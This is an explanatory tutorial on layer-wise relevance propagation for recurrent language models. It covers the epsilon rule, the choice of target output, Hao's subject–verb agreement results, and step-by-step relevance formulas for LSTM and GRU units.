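# Relevance propagation in recurrent networks: ranking hidden neurons by their contribution to a chosen output

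## What relevance propagation computes, and what is different in a recurrent network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single output score of a neural network. It starts from the score, divides it into shares and passes them backwards, layer by layer, until every neuron and input has a relevance, which is the portion of the score that LRP credits to it on that example. Positive relevance counts towards the output and negative relevance counts against it.

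*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers, to produce a heatmap of the pixels that led to a label such as "cat". Recurrent networks process a sequence one element at a time and carry a memory along. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) extended the rules to a recurrent network that rates film reviews, and Ding and colleagues published another extension the same year.

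In most of this work, relevance passes through the hidden neurons on its way to the pixels or words, which are what the researchers inspect. The same backward pass also gives every hidden neuron a relevance score, with no extra computation, and these scores could help identify which neurons inside the network produced the output. But evidence that LRP finds the right words does not show that its scores for hidden neurons are correct.

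### How a recurrent language model scores the next word

A language model estimates which word comes next. Given "The keys on the table", it should give "are" a higher probability than "is". Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, describe how a recurrent model does this. It converts each word in turn into a list of numbers, called its embedding. At each step, it computes new hidden-layer values from the current embedding and the hidden-layer values from the previous step. A final matrix converts the new values into a score, called a logit, for each word in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

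The example sentence is from Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, who studied a model with two recurrent layers, 650 hidden units to a layer and a vocabulary of 50,000. The sentence is harder than it looks. The singular "table" stands right beside the verb, while the plural "keys" is three words further back, so something in the hidden layers has to carry the plural across the gap. Simple recurrent networks tend to lose information over such distances. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in 1997, adds a separate memory to each hidden unit, with gates that control what enters it, what stays and what comes out:

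```
candidate     gₜ = tanh(W_g xₜ + U_g hₜ₋₁ + b_g)
input gate    iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + U_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i)
forget gate   fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + U_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f)
cell state    cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ
output gate   oₜ = σ(W_o xₜ + U_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o)
output        hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)
```

Here t is the time step, xₜ is the embedding of the current word, and hₜ₋₁ is the layer's output one step earlier. The matrices W and U hold the weights on those two inputs, and the vectors b are biases, which are constants added regardless of the input. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors position by position. Jurafsky and Martin leave the biases out of their version, but biases matter for LRP because they receive a share of the score.

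A unit is one position in all these vectors. It has one memory value, one output value, one candidate and three gates. Suppose a unit's memory is 2.0, its forget gate is 0.9, its input gate is 0.5 and its candidate is −0.4. The forget gate keeps 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8 of the old memory, the unit adds 0.5 × −0.4 = −0.2 (its write at this step), and the new cell state is 1.6. If the output gate is 0.7, the unit's output is 0.7 × tanh(1.6), or about 0.65.

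### Dividing a score into shares

Hao explains the idea behind LRP with a worker, Alice, who has two part-time jobs and pays tax on her combined income. If the jobs pay 600 and 400 a week and 800 remains after tax, LRP splits the 800 in proportion to gross pay, whatever the tax schedule, so 480 goes to the first job and 320 to the second.

That convention is sensible, but it does not measure what Alice would lose by quitting. If the first 500 is tax-free and the rest is taxed at 40 per cent, she would still take home 560 without the 400 job, so quitting would cost her 240 rather than 320. The same difference arises when someone ranks neurons by relevance and then switches the top ones off, because a neuron's relevance is its share of the output, not the effect of removing it.

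In an ordinary feed-forward layer, each neuron j adds up the values of the neurons below it, each multiplied by a weight, plus a bias. It then passes the sum zⱼ through an activation function such as tanh. Write aᵢ for the value of lower neuron i, wᵢⱼ for the weight between the two, and Rⱼ for the relevance that neuron j already holds. The epsilon rule of Bach and colleagues then gives neuron i

```
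Rᵢ = Σⱼ  [ aᵢ wᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) ] · Rⱼ      where  zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢ wᵢⱼ + bⱼ
```

The fraction in brackets is the part of zⱼ that neuron i supplied. Every upper neuron sends a share of its relevance down each of its connections, and a lower neuron's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives. The stabilizer ε is a small positive number (0.001 in the 2017 experiments of Arras and colleagues), and sign(zⱼ) is +1 or −1, so their product always moves the denominator away from zero. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) states the convention that relevance passes through an element-wise activation function unchanged. The analyst starts the pass by setting the relevance of one chosen output, the target, to that output's value and the relevance of every other output to zero.

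Take a target logit of 7 that four neurons and a bias of 2 produce together, with ε too small to matter.

| | Activation | Weight to the target | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Neuron B | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Neuron C | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Neuron D | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Bias | – | – | 2 |

Relevance is conserved here because the 7 units at the output equal the total passed to the layer below, including the bias. The four neurons receive only 5 of those units. The other 2 go to the bias, which has no inputs to pass them on to. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) treats the bias as a neuron that is always on, in which relevance gets trapped. The alternative is to spread the bias's share evenly over the neurons, which adds half a unit to each in this case. The neurons' relevance then sums to exactly 7, but each neuron is credited with something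 that none of them contributed. In the 2017 experiments, this was optional, and the biases absorbed their share by default.

One layer further down, the amount to divide is the neuron's relevance rather than its activation. Neuron B has an activation of 2 but a relevance of 3. If its activation came from one input contributing 2.5, another contributing −1 and a bias of 0.5, each part is multiplied by 1.5, giving shares of 3.75, −1.5 and 0.75, which add up to 3. An input can therefore receive more relevance than the neuron it feeds, as long as another input's contribution has the opposite sign.

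The relevance shares can become very large when large contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 5 and −4.99 sum to 0.01, so without a stabilizer, a relevance of 1 at that neuron splits into 500 and −499. Relevance is conserved, but the shares are useless. A stabilizer of 0.001 only reduces them to about 455 and −454. A larger one reduces them further by absorbing relevance. In the table's layer, a stabilizer of ε = 7 would halve every entry and absorb 3.5 of the total relevance of 7.

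Conservation also does not determine a single correct way to divide the score. Bach and colleagues give a counterexample, a rule that divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. With the table's figures, this rule gives 1, 3, 2 and 1. These add up to 7, as conservation requires, but neuron D, which lowered the score, gets credit for raising it. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy, so the choice of rule needs separate evidence.

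### Relevance, activation and gradient

The table also shows how relevance differs from two simpler measures, activation and gradient. Ranking the neurons by activation, or how strongly each one fires, puts A first, even though A's weight is so small that little of its activity reaches the target. The gradient is the rate at which the target changes as a neuron's value changes, which in a single linear layer is just the weight. Ranking by gradient puts C first, even though C is barely active on this example. Relevance puts B first because B is active and has a substantial weight.

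In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier, whose gradient is the same for every input and so cannot show that the model used a feature in one case but not in another. Multiplying each gradient by its input value fixes this, and in a linear layer the product (gradient × input) equals the relevance in the table.

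Gradient × input and the epsilon rule differ in how they treat activation functions. If a neuron's weighted sum is 3, its output is tanh(3), about 0.995, where the slope is only about 0.01. Gradient × input multiplies by that slope, which nearly eliminates the contributions passed down through the neuron. The epsilon rule passes all of the neuron's relevance down. Which is better depends on the question. A tiny change below a saturated neuron barely affects its output, but the inputs that saturated it still explain its value.

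In 2017, Arras and colleagues compared LRP with a gradient measure on a bidirectional LSTM with a hidden layer of size 60. They listed the words that scored highest for the class "very positive" across 2,210 test sentences. The squared gradient's list included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully", while LRP's included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous" (the word "wall" was on both). Part of this difference arises because squaring discards the gradient's sign, so the result is stronger evidence against squared gradients than against gradients in general. The comparison covered only words and did not examine whether the relevance of any hidden unit was right.

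### One unit, many time steps

LRP needs connections that run only from input to output, so that relevance can travel back along them and stop at the input. A recurrent network has a loop, because its hidden layer feeds itself. The standard remedy is to unroll the network in time, with a copy of the hidden layer for each word and each copy feeding the next. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the copies hold different values but share the same weights. *Recurrent Neural Networks*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, likewise describes the unrolled network as a feed-forward one whose layers share their parameters across time steps. The result is an acyclic graph, in which no path leads back to where it started. Arras and colleagues note that the LRP principle applies to any such graph, including an unrolled LSTM.

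Each unit therefore appears in the unrolled network once per time step. For "The keys on the table" it appears five times, with five memory values, five outputs and a relevance for each. A natural way to show this is a grid with units as rows and time steps as columns, coloured by the sign and size of the relevance. For the model that Hao studied, the five words make a grid of 650 by 5, or 3,250 cells, for each layer. The target is at the right-hand edge, after the last word, and relevance spreads leftwards from there. A unit that carries the plural of "keys" towards the verb might show up as a coloured streak from the second column on, and one that responds to a single word might show up as an isolated cell.

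In a heatmap of hidden units, the order of the rows is arbitrary, unlike the positions of pixels in an image, so a visible cluster of rows means nothing until someone sorts them. The heatmap can show the relevance of either the cell states or the outputs, and the two may look different. As with images, the colour scale affects which scores can be compared. In one of their image experiments, Bach and colleagues divided every score by the largest absolute score in the same image, which makes weak evidence look as vivid as strong evidence. They found that a single maximum over a whole set of images can be more appropriate, since it preserves the relative size of the scores. Comparing one unit across sentences involves the same choice between a maximum for each sentence and one for the whole set.

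Unrolling removes the loop, but the epsilon rule still does not settle how to handle two features of the LSTM. The first is its multiplications, because the rule only divides a sum among its terms. An LSTM unit multiplies the input gate by the candidate, the forget gate by the old memory, and the output gate by the squashed memory. When a gate of 0.5 multiplies a candidate of −0.4, no part of the resulting −0.2 can be assigned to one factor rather than the other, because setting either to zero makes the whole product zero. Samek and colleagues use the product x · y to show where a first-order decomposition breaks down, since near zero the two variables matter only jointly. The recurrent extensions differ mainly in how they handle these products. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018), for example, treats the gates as weights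 that change at every step. State-space models, a newer recurrent family, also contain products.

The other feature is the memory. A unit's cell state feeds both its output at the same step and its own cell state at the next, so relevance comes back to it by two routes and the analyst has to add them. If the forget gate stays close to 1 and the unit writes little, the same relevance moves back from column to column almost undiminished. A relevance of 2 that survives four steps appears in four entries of the unit's row, and their sum is 8, more than the whole logit of 7 in the earlier example. Conservation applies to a complete cut through the unrolled graph, not to a sum along a row. Hao scores a collection of units by adding up their relevances. This is safe for input words, since no input word feeds another, but one unit's cell states do feed one another, so adding them can count the same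 relevance more than once. Researchers are still working on how to account for this. *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026) assigns relevance to whole paths through an LSTM and defines the relevance of any set of neurons from those paths.

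## Choosing the output feature to explain

A relevance ranking of hidden units applies only to one target. After "The keys on the table", the units that contribute most to the logit of "are" may differ from those that contribute most to the difference between the logits of "are" and "is", even with the same network, sentence and backward rules. Both rankings can be correct because they measure contributions to different quantities.

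Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, apply LRP to the internal components of transformer language models. They note that relevance can start from the logit of the true class, the predicted class or any other class, or from a difference between logits. These are all weighted sums of logits, so one recipe gives the starting relevance for each:

```
target               F  = Σₙ wₙ yₙ
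starting relevance   Rₙ = wₙ yₙ
```

Here yₙ is the logit of word n and wₙ is the weight the analyst gives it. Most words have a weight of zero, so they start with no relevance. The starting relevances add up to F, which the backward pass divides among the units.

### One word's logit

The simplest target gives one word a weight of 1 and every other word 0. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016), which applies LRP to document classifiers, describes this as explaining a class "in isolation from other classes".

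Suppose two units, A and B, output 0.8 and 0.1 after the last word. Their weights to "are" are 2.5 and 1, and their weights to "is" are 1.5 and −3. Without biases, the logit of "are" is 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.1. A contributes 2.0 and B 0.1, so A looks twenty times as important.

But A also adds 1.2 to the logit of "is", so it may just be active whenever a verb is due, singular or plural. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, argue that this is a general problem with language models, because a word's score combines evidence about its part of speech, number, tense and meaning. In their example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Standard methods usually give the most credit to the word just before the prediction, here "from", which explains the "-ing" but not the choice of "barking" over "crying" or "walking".

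A single logit can also be misleading because the softmax function depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Suppose we subtract 2 from A's weight to every word in the vocabulary and add 5 to each of B's weights. The model's predictions stay the same for every sentence, but A now contributes 0.4 to the logit of "are" and B contributes 0.6, which reverses their ranking.

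A single score is a better target when a network has only one output, as in regression, or scores each label separately, because there is no competition between outputs to explain.

### The difference between two logits

Subtracting the logit of "is" from the logit of "are" removes whatever raises both equally. Relevance starts at 2.1 for "are" and −0.9 for "is", and each unit's relevance is the sum of what it receives from the two words.

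| Target | Start at "are" | Start at "is" | Relevance of A | Relevance of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "are" | 2.1 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Logit of "is" | 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| "are" minus "is" | 2.1 | −0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A still ranks first, but its share falls from 95 per cent to two thirds. B's share rises to a third because B lowers the logit of "is", which has no effect on the logit of "are". A unit with equal weights to both words would have a share of zero. The altered weights from the previous example also give 0.8 and 0.4, so this ranking does not depend on an arbitrary constant.

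Yin and Neubig tested whether such contrasts pick out better evidence. They took 12 types of grammatical test sentence, marked the input word that determines the correct grammar in each, and compared ordinary and contrastive versions of three explanation methods on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. The contrastive versions generally agreed better with the marked words, while the ordinary versions did not always beat random scores. For most methods, the advantage grew with the distance between the marked word and the prediction, which is encouraging for studies of memory. However, they tested gradient and erasure methods on transformers, not LRP or recurrent networks.

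Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the logit difference between two names as the output, in sentences where one person gives something to another. They compared LRP-based scores for internal activations with the effect of replacing those activations. In one set of layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for a gradient-based approximation. They summed the scores over the hidden dimensions before comparing them, so the result supports LRP for whole components of a transformer but doesn't show whether it ranks single neurons correctly.

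### Hao's study of subject–verb agreement

Hao used a target that contrasts two verb forms to study whether an LSTM language model matches verbs with their subjects or relies on accidental patterns in its training data. For "The keys on the table", the starting relevance of "are" is its logit, the starting relevance of "is" is the negative of its logit, and every other word in the vocabulary starts at zero.

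The test sentences came from Marvin and Linzen's collection, which uses fixed templates to control grammatical structure. Hao removed duplicates and capitalised the first word of each sentence. Capitalisation alone raised accuracy from 65 to 84 per cent on sentences with a prepositional phrase, probably because "The" at the start of a sentence is a cue that the next noun is the subject. Hao then added up the relevance of the words in each grammatical position and counted how often the subject noun had the largest total in absolute value.

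| Sentence type | Example | Correct verb form (%) | Subject has the largest relevance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The senators laugh | 100 | 65 |
| Prepositional phrase | The surgeon in front of the ministers laughs | 84 | 32 |
| Subject relative clause | The customer that hates the dancer laughs | 87 | 46 |
| Object relative clause, with "that" | The officers that the parents hate laugh | 69 | 16 |
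| Short coordination | The farmers smile and swim | 99 | 25 |

Across all sentence types, the two percentages had a correlation of 0.65. The relevance of the subject had almost no correlation with how common the noun was in the training data (−0.08), which is evidence against the model using noun frequency as a shortcut. Hao concludes that the model generally identifies the subject, except in object relative clauses. There, the other noun and the verb inside the clause received more relevance, and accuracy was not far above chance.

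The correlation is based on only ten sentence types, and short coordination does not fit it at all. Hao attributes this to the model taking the grammatical number of "swim" from "smile", since verbs joined by "and" normally share a subject. This is plausible, but the same relevance scores could arise if the model used the subject and LRP failed to assign relevance to it.

The results also show that subtracting a competitor does not completely isolate grammatical number. The word "the" is the same before singular and plural nouns, yet it often received as much relevance as the noun after it. Its relevance tended to offset the noun's, with a correlation of −0.73. The verb pair "like" and "likes" caused a different problem because "like" is also a preposition, so its logit can rise for reasons unrelated to a plural subject. When Hao removed sentences containing either form, accuracy on long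 coordinated sentences rose from 81 to 95 per cent.

All of these scores are for words, and Hao did not rank the model's hidden units.

### Probabilities

Readers usually care about a word's probability rather than its logit. A probability is not a sum of contributions, so the epsilon rule cannot divide it directly, but the slopes of the softmax function can serve as the weights wₙ. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, give these slopes as p(1 − p) for a target with probability p, and −p·pₙ for every other output n. With these weights, the target becomes

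```
F = p · (y − Σₙ pₙ yₙ)
```

where y is the target word's logit and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This is the gap between the word's logit and the average logit, with likely words counting most in the average. A probability therefore contains a contrast with the strongest competitors, which suits an analyst who has no particular alternative in mind.

If "are" and "is" were the only two words, F would be the difference between their logits multiplied by p(1 − p). In the earlier example, "are" has a probability of 0.77, so the multiplier is 0.18. A and B then receive 0.14 and 0.07, which leaves their order unchanged. But at a probability of 0.99 the multiplier falls to 0.01, so nearly all the relevance disappears for the most confident predictions. *Deep Relevance Regularization* (2019), a study of tumour classification, recommends logits for this reason. When an analyst adds up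 scores over many examples, the shrinkage also makes the uncertain ones dominate the total.

*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) favours the softmax output for image classifiers because it ties the explanation more closely to the prediction. This advice conflicts less with using logits than it seems to, because much of the benefit comes from including the competing classes, and a difference of logits includes a competitor without the softmax's shrinkage.

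How much it helps to explain a probability instead of a raw score may depend on the number of classes. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, joined sentences from different documents and checked whether the most relevant word came from a document of the predicted class. For a convolutional network with 20 newsgroup topics, gradient × input succeeded 89 per cent of the time with the raw score and 81 per cent with the probability. For a similar network that classified reviews as positive or negative, it succeeded 86 per cent of the time with the raw score and 95 per cent with the probability. Their explanation is that training does little to make a two-class network separate evidence for one class from evidence against the other, so either score alone can miss part of the evidence. They suggest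 using one output whose sign indicates the class. A choice between "are" and "is" also has two classes, and the logit difference can serve as that output.

### Sets of words

A single pair of verbs can have peculiarities, as "like" and "likes" do. To study plural agreement more generally, an analyst can give ten plural verbs a weight of 0.1 each and their singular forms a weight of −0.1 each. Each verb's starting relevance is its logit times its weight. Evidence specific to one pair then counts for less, while evidence for plurals in general adds up across the pairs. Equal weights give a rare verb as much influence as a common one, so the analyst may prefer to weight the verbs by their probability.

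The contrasting set can also include every other output. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) notes that a pixel can be highly relevant to a class without distinguishing it from the others, so it contrasts the target with a "virtual class" made up of all the other outputs. As Iwana and colleagues describe it, the target starts with its logit as relevance, and the negative of that value is split across the other outputs. In their comparison on pictures containing a zebra and other objects, ordinary LRP also highlighted the other objects, while the contrastive version picked out the zebra.

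This starting relevance is poorly suited to ranking hidden units because it does not add up to a difference of logits. In the two-word example, it puts 2.1 on "are" and −2.1 on "is". A supplies 95 per cent of the logit of "are" but 133 per cent of the smaller logit of "is", since B's contribution to "is" is negative. Under the epsilon rule, A therefore receives 2.0 − 2.8 = −0.8 and B receives 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. A's score has the wrong sign, because A raises "are" by 0.8 more than it raises "is". The method of Iwana and colleagues can go wrong in the same way, because it starts from the softmax slopes without multiplying them by the logits. To explain a difference, an analyst should start from the weighted logits.

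### Classifiers and probes

Some features do not correspond to any word, such as whether a review is positive. A classifier applied to the final hidden state h computes a score w·h + b for each class, where w is the class's weight vector and b is its bias. This score is the starting relevance, and it divides among the units and the bias just as a logit does.

Poerner and colleagues treated agreement this way, training an LSTM with 50 hidden units to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. When the prediction was right, the subject had the highest relevance 86 per cent of the time. Hao cautions against comparing this with the language-model results, since a network trained specifically to predict number may work differently.

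An analyst can also fit a linear classifier, known as a linear probe, to the hidden states of a trained language model. The probe can detect whether the subject is plural even before a verb is due, but the language model may not use that information. The highest-ranked units for a probe are those that the probe relies on, and they could have almost no influence on the next word. To explain the model's next-word prediction, the analyst needs a target built from the model's own logits.

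When a classifier makes a mistake, the explanation can target either the true class or the predicted one. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* used the true class when deleting words to test the methods, but generally recommends the predicted class for understanding individual decisions. It found heatmaps for the predicted class more helpful and argues that this makes sense because the model is most confident about that class. The choice mattered because the paper's sentiment classifier was right only 46.3 per cent of the time on a five-point scale. The classifier got "it never fails to engage us" wrong, and the heatmap suggested that the strong sentiment of "fails" had outweighed "never".

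Using the predicted class's score minus the true class's score as the output feature would explain a wrong prediction more directly. In a language model, the "true" word is only the one that came next in the text. Several others may be equally acceptable, so predicting a different word need not be an error.

The predicted class is a poor target if its score does not depend on the input. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) gives an example, an LSTM with hand-chosen weights and one hidden unit that determines whether a string contains more a's than b's. The unit's output is the score for "True", while a bias fixes the score for "False" at about 0.22. Given "abb", the network correctly outputs "False", but every input has zero relevance for that class because the entire score comes from the bias. The unit's output is about −0.43, so "False" minus "True" is 0.65,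 of which 0.43 is attributed to the unit. Explaining the difference therefore shows that the network chose "False" because the score for "True" was low. A trained classifier could behave similarly if one of its classes acts as a default.

### A hidden state as the target

The target can also be a hidden unit. Suppose a unit at a given time step ranks first for "are" minus "is". To find out what produced its value, the analyst can start a new backward pass from that unit at that time step, setting its starting relevance to its value and that of all other units to zero. This pass ranks earlier units by their contribution to the chosen unit. The scores are in that unit's scale, so they are not shares of the original logit difference.

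In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017) used hidden states as targets in a Chinese-to-English translation model. The model had gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are similar to LSTM units but have no separate cell state, and an attention mechanism, which weights each Chinese word when the model produces an English word. They trained it on 1.25 million sentence pairs and computed the relevance of words to six kinds of internal vector, from the hidden states that encode the Chinese sentence to the embedding of the English word. They set the starting relevance of each neuron in the chosen vector to the neuron's own value, then added the results over all the neurons in the vector and all the dimensions of each word.

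The relevance maps sometimes showed things that the attention weights did not. When the model produced the word "visit", attention was correctly focused on the corresponding Chinese word, but the map also assigned substantial relevance to "my", the English word the model had just written. In another sentence, the model wrote "we will talk about development" where the Chinese meant that there would be no development to speak of. It failed to translate the Chinese word for "not", even though that word had the highest attention weight and the highest relevance. High relevance to a hidden state therefore does not guarantee that a word is translated correctly.

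Adding over all the neurons in a vector makes the sum of their values the target. This is an odd target because positive and negative values can cancel, and the sign of a hidden neuron is arbitrary. A GRU can store the negative of a neuron's value and, with suitable changes to the weights, produce the same translation, but the sum and its relevance map would change. Starting from one neuron or weighting each neuron by its effect on a chosen output avoids this problem.

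Ding and colleagues support their method with case studies of individual translations, and *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* points out that they checked it only by looking at the results. Their maps show how much each word contributed to the hidden states, so the study does not test whether LRP ranks hidden units correctly.

### Behaviours that span several words

Some behaviours span several words, so the analyst has to choose which word to start from. Ding and colleagues started where a translation visibly went wrong. When the model left out part of a sentence, they examined the end-of-sentence marker, which had appeared too early. When it wrote "in the history of the history of the history", they examined the second "history", where the repetition began.

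If a behaviour shows up at several positions, the analyst can add the targets. In "The keys on the table are in their usual place", the plural affects both "are" and "their", so the target could be the logit of "are" minus that of "is" at one position, plus the logit of "their" minus that of "its" at the other. The forward pass fixes how relevance divides on the way back, so starting from both positions at once gives the same result as running two backward passes and adding the maps. Seeing the maps separately is still useful, because if the logit difference is 4 at "are" and 1 at "their", the combined ranking mostly reflects the verb.

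The model may also use different mechanisms at these positions. By the time it reaches "their", it has received "are" as an input and can take the plural from there, much as Hao suggests it takes the number of "swim" from "smile". The units that rank highest for "their" may therefore be those that pass on information from the verb, rather than those that retained the plural from "keys". To study how the model retains the plural, the analyst should start at "are", the first position where the plural makes a difference.

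The natural target for a whole phrase is its log-probability, the sum of the log-probabilities of its words. At each position, the weight is 1 − p for the word in the phrase and −pₙ for every other word n. Comparing two phrases is harder because the network receives different inputs after the first word where they differ, so its hidden units have different values. From that point on, each phrase needs its own forward and backward pass.

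## Passing relevance back through an LSTM, step by step

Once an analyst has chosen a target and set its starting relevance, the backward pass works through the LSTM's equations from last to first. The epsilon rule divides relevance among the terms of a sum. Products of a gate and a signal need a separate rule, usually the signal-take-all rule, which Arras and colleagues proposed in their 2017 work on film reviews. It gives all of a product's relevance to the signal and none to the gate.

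### The backward pass

The analyst first runs the network forward and stores every value. In the formulas below, R( ) is relevance and [k] indicates unit k. V contains the readout weights, y contains the logits, and aₜ[j] is the weighted sum inside the tanh of unit j's candidate. The formulas omit the small stabilizer in every denominator.

1. Readout to unit outputs. At the last step T, each unit's output receives its share of every logit that holds relevance.
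   `R(h_T[k]) = Σₙ ( V[n,k] · h_T[k] / y[n] ) · R(y[n])`
2. Output to cell state. The output gate receives nothing and the tanh passes relevance on unchanged, so the cell state receives everything.
   `R(c_T[k]) = R(h_T[k])`
3. Cell state to write and previous cell state. The cell state is a sum of two terms, and each receives its proportion.
   `R(writeₜ[k]) = ( iₜ[k] · gₜ[k] / cₜ[k] ) · R(cₜ[k])`
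   `carryₜ₋₁[k] = ( fₜ[k] · cₜ₋₁[k] / cₜ[k] ) · R(cₜ[k])`
4. Write to candidate. The input gate receives nothing.
   `R(gₜ[k]) = R(writeₜ[k])`
5. Candidate to the current input and all previous unit outputs. The bias receives a share as well, which goes no further.
   `R(xₜ[d]) = Σⱼ ( W_g[j,d] · xₜ[d] / aₜ[j] ) · R(gₜ[j])`
   `R(hₜ₋₁[k]) = Σⱼ ( U_g[j,k] · hₜ₋₁[k] / aₜ[j] ) · R(gₜ[j])`
6. Merge and repeat. Each earlier cell state adds what its output received to what it received directly from the later cell state. The pass then returns to step 3, one time step earlier, and stops after the first word.
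   `R(cₜ₋₁[k]) = R(hₜ₋₁[k]) + carryₜ₋₁[k]`

The order matters because a unit's output feeds the candidates of all the units in its layer at the next time step. The analyst has to collect the relevance shares from all of them before dividing that unit's relevance further. Ding and colleagues state this for networks in general. Their algorithm visits neurons in backward topological order, so it processes each neuron only after all the neurons it feeds. If the target includes logits at several positions, the readout also adds relevance to the unit outputs at the earlier positions.

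The unit from the first worked example keeps 1.8 of its old memory and writes −0.2, which gives a cell state of 1.6. Suppose its output has a relevance of 0.8 at the last step. The cell state receives all of this relevance and divides it between the old memory and the write. The old memory receives 1.8/1.6 of the 0.8, which is 0.9, and the write receives −0.1, which passes to the candidate. The candidate of about −0.4 comes from a weighted sum of −0.42. If the current word contributed −0.60 to this sum, the previous outputs 0.15 and the bias 0.03, they receive relevances of about −0.14, 0.04 and 0.01. The word's relevance is negative because the word made the unit subtract from a memory that was raising the target.

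Poerner and colleagues treat gates as weights that change. Hao uses the same product rule but describes the output gate as part of the activation function, so relevance passes through the gate and the tanh together. In both descriptions, the gate is not a neuron that could receive relevance.

Hao writes the share of the previous outputs as a single vector fraction with U_g hₜ₋₁ in the numerator. Read literally, this fraction has one entry for each candidate that received a contribution, but ranking hidden units requires one entry for each unit that supplied one. Poerner and colleagues write out the sum over candidates, as in step 5, so their version is better for scoring hidden units.

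A simple check on an implementation is to add the cell-state relevances of all units at one time step to the relevance of all later words and biases. The total should equal the target, apart from what the stabilizers absorb. The formula that Arras and colleagues used in 2017 redistributes even the stabilizer's share equally among the neurons below. Relevance can also go missing at the start of the sequence. Poerner and colleagues set the initial memory and output to zero, so neither can receive any. If a language model carries its memory over from an earlier passage, some relevance will remain in that memory.

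As a shortcut, the analyst can run ordinary backpropagation with the gates held constant and the slope of each tanh replaced by its output divided by its input. Multiplying the result by each value gives that value's relevance, because every share in the algorithm is proportional to the value that receives it. For the saturated neuron in the earlier comparison with gradient × input, this ratio is 0.33, while the slope is about 0.01. Poerner and colleagues note a similar equivalence in networks whose activations are all rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative sums and the sum itself otherwise. In those networks, the epsilon rule with a vanishing stabilizer gives the same result as gradient × input.

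### Stacked layers

In a network with two recurrent layers, such as Hao's language model, the upper layer receives the lower layer's outputs in place of word embeddings. Step 5 therefore passes relevance to the lower units at the same time step instead of to the word. A lower unit's output receives relevance from the upper layer's candidates at that step and from its own layer's candidates one step later. The unit's cell state then adds the relevance that comes back through its own memory. The analyst can finish the upper layer for the whole sentence before starting on the lower one.

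The two layers' scores should not be added together, because the lower layer's relevance has already passed through the upper layer and would be counted twice. The scores of Hao's 1,300 units are therefore not 1,300 separate portions of the target.

The film-review model of Arras and colleagues instead uses two LSTMs side by side, one processing the sentence forwards and the other backwards. The readout combines their final outputs. Relevance splits between the two LSTMs at the readout, then travels back through each one separately, from the last word it processed to the first.

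### Gated recurrent units

In a GRU, the type of unit in Ding and colleagues' translation model, a single value serves as both memory and output:

```
candidate   gₜ = tanh(W_g xₜ + U_g (rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + b_g)
output      hₜ = kₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − kₜ) ⊙ gₜ
```

The update gate kₜ sets how much of its old value a unit keeps, and the reset gate rₜ scales the old values used to compute the candidates. Some papers instead define the update gate as the share of the new value. Both kₜ and 1 − kₜ count as gates, so neither receives relevance.

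Each unit now has a single relevance per time step, so there is no separate step for passing relevance from the output to the cell state. The unit's relevance is split between its old value, in proportion to kₜhₜ₋₁, and its candidate, in proportion to (1 − kₜ)gₜ. The candidate passes its share to the current word and to the old values of all units. Each old value therefore still receives relevance both directly from the same unit's later value and indirectly through the candidates.

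*Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies these rules to networks that keep a memory vector for each member of a changing graph, such as the users of a social platform. A GRU updates a member's memory after each interaction. Liu and colleagues write each backward step as a matrix whose columns sum to 1, and multiplying it by the relevances above gives the relevances below. The matrices depend only on the forward pass, so the same ones work for every target. Liu and colleagues use this to trace every neuron of a member's final representation back at once. An analyst could likewise rank units for many words without recomputing the matrices.

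They also leave the bias out of the denominator. This spreads the bias's share over the other terms in proportion to their size, whereas the earlier example spread it evenly.

Hidden units can get different scores depending on whether the reset gate is applied before or after the matrix U_g. In the equations above, the gate scales each old value before U_g mixes them, so a unit's share in any candidate contains that unit's own reset gate. In the forward equations of Liu and colleagues, the gate comes after the matrix, so the share should contain the reset gate of the unit that receives the contribution, but their printed backward formula uses the gate of the unit that supplies it. It is therefore safest to derive the shares from the forward equations of the network in question.

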